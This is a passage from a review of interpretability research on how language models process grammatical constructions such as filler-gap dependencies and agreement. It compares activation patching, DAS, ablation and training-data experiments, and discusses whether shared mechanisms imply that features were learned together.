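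Accuracy also improved on several other types of sentence, including those with polarity items and those with agreement across a distracting phrase. The heads may therefore track sentence structure more generally, and if so, the family that depends on them includes more than filler-gap dependencies. Gains on *islands*, constructions that do not permit a gap, are less surprising, since *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) treats islands as cases where the general filler-gap mechanism is blocked. Scaling up other heads by the same factors would help show how much of the improvement is specific to these three.

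#### Do trained directions overfit?

Kumon and Yanaka also tested DAS on their own sentences. They trained directions on sentences with one vocabulary, then tested them on new sentences with the same vocabulary and on sentences with entirely different words and a second template. The directions failed to generalise to the different words, while activation patching gave similar results on both sets. For attention outputs, DAS gave lower scores even with familiar words, especially in the early and middle layers, where patching had found the important heads.

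A direction has one adjustable number for each entry of the vector, so training can fit it to particular words. The weaker transfer between "who" and "what" in the 2025 experiments is consistent with this. But a direction that worked only for the training words is very unlikely to have transferred to held-out constructions and not to the controls. The objection mainly weakens conclusions drawn from the scores about how general the common code is and where the mechanism lies.

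Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) later addressed part of the objection in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. They trained directions in one language and tested them in others, using 15 languages and four models. Directions for number agreement, pronoun gender and filler-gap dependencies transferred better to the same construction in other languages than to different constructions. Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar. Kryvosheieva and colleagues, who studied 57 languages, also found that agreement units overlapped more between languages with similar grammar.

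The 2026 project also tested number agreement and filler-gap sentences with new continuations, and the transfer mostly remained above the controls, so the directions probably do not merely promote particular output words. This test was less demanding than Kumon and Yanaka's because it kept the earlier part of each sentence the same.

### Swapping activity and removing it

DAS and activation patching swap activity between two sentences, whereas most ablations try to remove information. Counterfactual ablation is the closest to a swap, and it leaves in place anything a head writes on both sentences. A swap can therefore miss a signal such as "the verb of this clause comes next", which the model needs both for the sentences with "that" and for those with "who".

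Redundancy affects swaps and removals differently. Suppose two heads both carry information about "who" to the verb, and either one is enough. Removing one does no damage, but swapping the residual stream after both heads can change the prediction completely, because the new value replaces everything they wrote. A successful swap shows that changing the activity at that point is enough to change the answer. Damage from removal shows that the model needed what was removed, unless the damage is an artefact of the value put in its place.

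Within a feature family, transfer of a direction between constructions shows that later layers read the same code in each, but not that the same component writes it. Ten heads could each write "a gap is coming" along the same direction for a different construction, and a direction learned on nine constructions would work on the tenth. Removing one head would still impair only the construction it handles. If removing a component impairs several constructions together, that is better evidence that they depend on it, provided that the damage isn't general.

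#### Tests that disable components

Few experiments on grammar have come close to measuring joint damage. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports one in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers took 1% of a selected class of neurons in groups of four layers and ablated only the negative values these neurons compute before their activation function. Errors on BLiMP rose sharply for subject-verb agreement and ellipsis (sentences that leave out words the reader can fill in), and less for agreement between determiners and nouns.

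This grouping differs from the one that the overlap of units suggests. The damage links subject-verb agreement to ellipsis, perhaps because both can relate distant words, and separates it somewhat from another kind of agreement. But the difference may partly reflect unequal margins in the intact model. The early layers were the most sensitive, and damage there probably affects many abilities.

Features for grammatical errors have also proved hard to ablate selectively. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) tested 13 kinds of error. As predicted, ablating the features most associated with an error raised the probability of ungrammatical sentences more than random ablations did. In most cases it also affected well-formed sentences, often by a similar amount.

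In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four heads in GPT-2 small that attend from verbs to their subjects. In sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", they forced all four heads to attend only from the verb to "bed". If the model relied on these heads to find the subject, it should then prefer "made" to "blooming" as the next word. On a scale from 0 (the model treats "bed" as the subject) to 1 (it treats "flower" as the subject), the average fell only from 0.94 to 0.72.

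Timkey and Linzen compared the effect of redirecting the subject heads with that of redirecting random sets of four heads. On the pairs of continuations, the random sets had a larger effect in 12% of simulations, which is too often to conclude that the subject heads matter more than random ones. On a measure that uses all possible next words, the random sets had a larger effect in 3.5% of simulations. Timkey and Linzen suggest that information about the subject may also be available elsewhere in the network. The results cover only 48 sentences with one structure, but they are a good reason not to infer a head's role from where it attends.

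### Grammar and arithmetic

If grammatical constructions share mechanisms, arithmetic might share them too, because expressions such as 2 × (3 + 1) are nested, as sentences are. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared ten tasks in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they selected the 2.5% of connections between components that seemed to matter most, using EAP-IG, the method with which Li and Subramani found heavily overlapping circuits.

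They compared the circuits by overlap and by transfer. Overlap is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. To measure transfer, they kept one task's circuit, replaced the activity on all other connections with activity from an altered prompt, and measured performance on another task. A transfer score of 1 means the circuit alone matches the full model's preference for the right answer, and 0 means it does no better than the full model on the altered prompt. The table gives some of the scores for Qwen3-8B.

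| Circuit kept | Sums | Subject-verb agreement | Pronoun gender | Parsing a sum | Parsing a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 0.60 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.24 | 1.13 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Pronoun gender | 0.23 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Parsing a sum | 0.24 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Parsing a sentence | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.69 |

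The circuit for sums doesn't work at all for grammatical agreement, and the agreement circuit works only slightly for sums. But the circuit for sums written in digits scores 0.53 on sums written in words, close to the 0.57 scored by the circuit for word sums. So different symbols can't be the only reason that arithmetic and grammar are separate.

The two parsing tasks were the most direct test of a common mechanism for nested structure. In one, the model has to identify which part of a sum to calculate first. In the other, it has to give the main word of the smallest phrase in a short sentence. The circuit for each task does little for the other. Oddly, the circuits for agreement and pronoun gender score 0.31 and 0.35 on parsing a sum, more than half the score of that task's own circuit. Much of this seems to come from scoring only the first token of the answer. These circuits did worse when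 the researchers scored the whole answer.

How well the circuit for one grammatical task works on the other depends on the model, so it would be too broad to claim that language models in general share a mechanism for pronoun gender and subject-verb agreement. The pronoun gender circuit scores 0.94 on subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B but 0.22 in Qwen3-8B. The subject-verb agreement circuit scores about 0.5 on pronoun gender in both models but 0.07 in Gemma 2 2B.

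Circuits for most pairs of tasks overlapped little, even when transfer was substantial. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found a similar contrast. Their circuits for five tasks about linguistic form did not overlap especially much, but they performed one another's tasks better than other circuits did. Kisako and colleagues suggest that a few connections may account for much of the performance on several tasks, while a simple count of shared connections weights them all equally. They warn against treating low overlap as proof of independence.

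### Which evidence supports which claim

The studies use "shared mechanism" for findings of quite different kinds.

| Claim | Overlap | Transfer | Joint damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different kinds of agreement share a mechanism | Moderate, and only slightly above the control with odd meanings | Between subject-verb agreement and pronoun gender in some models | Not measured for the shared units |
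| Filler-gap constructions share a mechanism | The same few heads matter for all seven | Directions work on held-out constructions | Not measured, but scaling the heads changes accuracy |
| Polarity contexts lack a common mechanism | Different components matter in different contexts | Not measured | Not measured |
| Grammar and arithmetic are largely separate | Low | Low from arithmetic to agreement, slightly higher in reverse | Not measured |

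The filler-gap claim has the best support because two different methods agree. Its heads were also chosen by the effect of swapping their activity, whereas the agreement units were chosen because they responded differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The most useful next step for the agreement claim would be to fill in the rest of the damage table, since the sets of units have already been identified.

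For filler-gap dependencies, an experimenter could remove heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 from Pythia 1B and test all seven constructions, agreement with and without a distracting phrase, and the capital cities. If only the filler-gap sentences failed, the heads would be specific to that family. If agreement across a distracting phrase also failed, that would support the broader role that the scaling results suggest. If nothing failed, the experimenter would need to search for backups before rejecting a shared mechanism, because a swap can change the answer even when another route could have produced it.

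## Does a mechanism shared now mean that the features were learned together?

In Pythia 1B, all seven filler-gap constructions share some attention heads. These heads may have implemented a single rule from the start, which the model then extended to each construction, or they may have replaced separate solutions later in training. As with the list family, ablating the finished model can't distinguish between these histories.

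Separate mechanisms now don't show that the features were learned separately, either. A model might start with one rough rule for all the constructions and split it into specialised versions as it is trained on more examples of each. None of the experiments below recorded such a split, so this is only a possibility so far.

The answer also depends on whether "learned together" means learned at the same time or from a shared origin. Timing alone can't establish a shared origin. Two features may emerge at the same point in training only because both are common in the text. A rare construction may emerge long after a common one and still share an origin with it, because the model reuses what it has already learned.

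### Repeating the test during training

Developers of some open models publish *checkpoints*, copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. An experimenter can repeat an ablation or a swap at each one. If a family of features shared a mechanism from the start, removing it should harm every member the model has learned so far, and each new member should depend on it as soon as it appears. If the members began with separate mechanisms that later merged, each ablation at an early checkpoint should harm only one member, while at later checkpoints a single ablation should harm them all.

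Kumon and Yanaka repeated their swaps at six checkpoints of Pythia 1B, from step 1,000 to the final step, 143,000. They compared embedded questions ("I know who the man liked") with pseudo-clefts ("Who the man liked was..."), which are about 15 times rarer in a standard collection of English sentences. Swapping the residual stream had nearly its final effect on embedded questions by step 4,000, but its effect on pseudo-clefts was still below its final level at step 10,000. Swaps of single heads approached their final effect sooner for both constructions. By the end of training, both constructions relied on the same mechanism.

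Kumon and Yanaka conclude that constructions converge on the shared mechanism at a speed that depends on their frequency. This is consistent with two histories: the model may have built the mechanism for embedded questions and later used it for pseudo-clefts too, or pseudo-clefts may have had their own weak mechanism, which the shared one replaced. Checking which heads pseudo-clefts used while their effect was still small could distinguish the two. The paper describes no stage at which they used different heads, which slightly favours the first history. But pseudo-clefts caught up between steps 10,000 and 143,000, and there was no checkpoint in that interval.

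Low scores early in training are also hard to interpret. Swapping the whole stream at the last word, after the last layer, gives the model's prediction for the other sentence, so the effect of this swap measures how well the model tells the two sentences apart. A low score at step 10,000 may therefore mean that the model has not yet learned pseudo-clefts well, even if it already processes them in the same way as questions. Dividing each head's effect by the effect of the full swap at the same checkpoint would help to show whether the route itself had changed.

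#### A model trained on a child's share of text

Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, studied two constructions during a much smaller training run. They trained a model with the GPT-2 small architecture on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child hears by the age of 12. At each of 19 checkpoints, they used DAS to learn one direction for the filler-gap distinction from questions ("Who did the teacher like?") and another from topicalization ("The author, the teacher liked"), which is very rare in speech to children. They then tested each direction on both constructions. These are the scores after 100 million tokens, on the same kind of log-odds scale as the earlier DAS experiments.

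| Direction learned on | Effect on questions | Effect on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Within questions, the score was about 0.8 after 1 million tokens and about 3 after 10 million. All four scores rose during training. If the model had first learned two unrelated solutions and merged them later, the scores within each construction should have risen while transfer stayed near zero. Desai and Nair describe no such stage. But transfer did not reach the level of the effects within each construction. The topicalization direction had 74% as much effect on questions as the questions' own direction, and the question direction had 63% as much effect on topicalization as topicalization's own direction. A common part and parts specific to each construction seem to have developed at the same time.

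The researchers expected better transfer from the common construction to the rare one, but found the opposite. They suggest that the model saw enough questions to develop a representation specific to them, whereas what it learned about topicalization had to be more general. This explanation is attractive because a model with few examples of a construction would have to rely on what it learned from others. It is less clear how long the difference lasts. The model made ten passes through its corpus, and according to the paper's text, the two directions of transfer became about equal in the later passes. According to one of its captions, however, the difference persisted.

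#### Routes that change between checkpoints

A model can replace one solution with another while its score stays the same or improves. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, observed this in a tiny transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs, which learned to match images with labels given earlier in the same input. Partway through training, the first layer's heads contributed directly to the right answers. By the end, the second layer's heads had taken over, so cutting the first layer's direct path to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

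A head can also stay important while its function changes, as Yin and Steinhardt found for many function-vector heads that began as induction heads. An experimenter who tests only the finished model's important heads at earlier checkpoints could miss the original solution, so the search for components has to start afresh at each checkpoint.

### Changing the training text

Checkpoints show the order in which features appear, but not whether learning one helped the model learn another. To test this, researchers remove some examples from the training text and train a new model on the rest. If the model learns a construction together with related ones, it should still learn much of the construction without any examples of it, and should do worse when the related constructions are removed too. If the model learns the construction separately, it should fail to learn it without examples, and removing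 related constructions should matter no more than removing any other text.

Grammar suits this design better than lists do, because a model that was never trained on the months in order would not have learned their order, however good its "add one" step was.

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", in which "a" unexpectedly precedes a plural noun. They found 2,448 instances in a corpus of 100 million words, about 0.02% of its utterances. They trained transformers on the full corpus and on a copy without these instances, repeating other text so that every model saw the same number of tokens. To get a test item right, a model had to prefer the correct phrase to all four corrupted versions, so guessing would score 6.25%.

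Models trained on the full corpus scored about 70%, and those that had never seen the construction scored 47%. Models trained on text in which every instance had an impossible word order, as in "ninety whopping a pages", scored only 37% on that order. The rest of English seems to help models learn the real construction in a way that it does not help with an arbitrary one. A few missed instances probably don't explain the result, because scrambling only 300 of the 2,448 instances and leaving the others in place hardly changed the scores.

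#### Which related phrases helped?

Misra and Mahowald then removed possible sources of this knowledge along with the construction itself. One possible source was phrases that treat a plural amount as a single thing, such as "a few days" or "six months is a long time". Without them, the unseen construction became 36.5% less likely on average. Removing phrases such as "the usual forty dollars" had almost no effect, although they look more like the construction. Removing a large random portion of text as a control did less harm than removing the plural-amount phrases.

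When the models had seen the construction itself, removing the related phrases made much less difference. The two kinds of evidence can partly substitute for each other, like a component and its backup. An experimenter who removed only the related phrases would find a small effect and might wrongly conclude that they don't help the models learn the construction. The two-by-two design for redundant components works here too, with the construction's own examples as A and the related phrases as B.

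This is good evidence that learning one kind of phrase helps with another, but the help need not come from a shared grammatical mechanism. Adjectives are normally about 15 times as common as numerals after "a" or "an", and making the two equally common there was one of the most harmful changes. That change also strongly affected a simple model that only counts four-word sequences, so part of what the transformers learned may be which word tends to come next. Misra and Mahowald did not ablate any components, so it is unknown whether the transformers use the same components for "a few days" and "a beautiful five days".

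#### Adding examples instead

Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, tested whether extra training examples of one filler-gap construction improve a model's handling of others. They added 864 sentences to an LSTM's training data of 90 million English tokens. Half were clefts ("It is these snacks that Mary bought today") and half were similar sentences without a gap. If the constructions share an origin, the model should also improve on other filler-gap constructions, but if their origins are separate, it should improve only on clefts.

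The extra sentences did not improve the model's grasp of simple sentences in any of the constructions, but they did change how it handled islands, where a gap is not allowed. The model became more sensitive to islands in clefts, and perhaps in embedded questions, but less sensitive to them in sentences such as "These snacks are tough to buy here". The researchers conclude that the model learned the constructions piecemeal, from superficial properties of the text.

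The evidence for piecemeal learning is weaker than it first appears. The original model already handled simple clefts, embedded questions and "tough" sentences, so topicalization was the only construction it still had to learn. In a second experiment, Howitt and colleagues added 864 examples of topicalization, and the model learned only half of the pattern: it came to expect a gap after a filler, but not an object when there was no filler. Since that many direct examples did not fully teach the construction, we should not expect the same number of clefts to teach it indirectly. The harm to "tough" sentences also shows that learning one construction affected another, though not in the way a shared rule would.

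#### Learning by another route

Removing examples of one construction from the training text can also change how complex the remaining text is. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) reports that removing direct examples of several grammatical patterns had no consistent effect, and that models sometimes did better without them. One suggested reason is that direct examples of certain questions are complex sentences, so the remaining text was simpler and perhaps easier to learn from. A control should therefore remove the same number of other sentences, matched for complexity.

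The kind of network may matter too. Howitt and colleagues defend their use of an LSTM by citing Patil and colleagues (2024), who found that LSTMs and transformers trained on the same amount of text are about equally good at grammatical generalisation. But the 2026 results suggest that the two may rely on different sources of information, even when both succeed.

Altering the training text can also change the mechanism a model learns. In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) trained copies of GPT-2 small on English text in which they had deleted, shuffled or moved words such as "the" and "in". Models trained on natural text did best on a grammar benchmark. They also relied more on these words when processing sentences, and developed attention heads specialised for them.

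If a model learns clefts without having seen any, the experimenter still has to find out how it processes them. The experimenter first has to search again for the heads that handle questions, because a head with the same number may do something else in a newly trained model. If ablating those heads also destroys the model's ability with clefts, then questions and clefts share a mechanism, and the model must have learned it from constructions other than clefts. If clefts survive the ablation, the model may process them with a different mechanism, or backup components may have taken over from the ablated heads.

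### Blocking a component while the model learns

A third design keeps the training text unchanged and disables part of the model throughout training. If the features have a shared origin, disabling their common component should prevent or delay all of them, and more than disabling a comparable component would. If the features began separately and merged later, they should still appear at the usual time in their own components, and only the merger should be prevented.

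Singh and colleagues built software that can hold any activation at a chosen value at every step of training. Each input to their model contained two labelled images followed by a third image from one of the same two classes, and the model had to label the third. The labels changed at random from one input to the next, so memorising them did not help. The model at first guessed between the two labels, then its accuracy suddenly rose to 99.99% as induction heads formed in the second layer.

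In the finished model, removing the strongest of the eight second-layer heads lowered performance by about one percentage point, and removing any other head had almost no effect. The researchers then retrained the model from the same initial weights with only one second-layer head active, once for each head. Every head learned to solve the task alone, so no particular head was necessary, though learning took longer than in the full model.

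This makes a negative result very hard to interpret. Suppose an experimenter blocks, during training, the component that weekdays, months and numbers share in the finished model, and all three still appear. Another head may have learned to do the same thing, so the three lists could still have a shared origin. The length of each list's delay and a new round of ablations in the blocked model are both more informative than the final score. If one replacement serves all three lists, the model tends to learn them in a common way even when it has to use different parts. If each list has its own replacement, the model can learn them separately, but it may not do so in normal training.

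The heads also seem to affect one another's learning. When each head learned alone, the strongest head in the full model was the fastest, but the second strongest was the third slowest. Singh and colleagues suggest that the strongest head may have helped the second strongest to form earlier in the full model. Blocking one component can therefore delay another even if the two never work on the same input feature, so the experimenter needs to compare that delay with the delay from blocking other components.

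Holding an activation at a useful value can reveal more than switching it off. Singh and colleagues fixed parts of the computation this way and identified three smaller circuits whose interaction seems to cause the sudden rise in accuracy. One of them copies the label to the output, a step that earlier researchers had often thought was easy to learn. Their model had only one task, but the same approach could test a family. An experimenter could supply the output of a finished "add one" step from the start of training. If only the lack of that step had been delaying the lists, they should all appear early. If months still appeared late, something specific to months, such as learning their order, was probably causing the delay.
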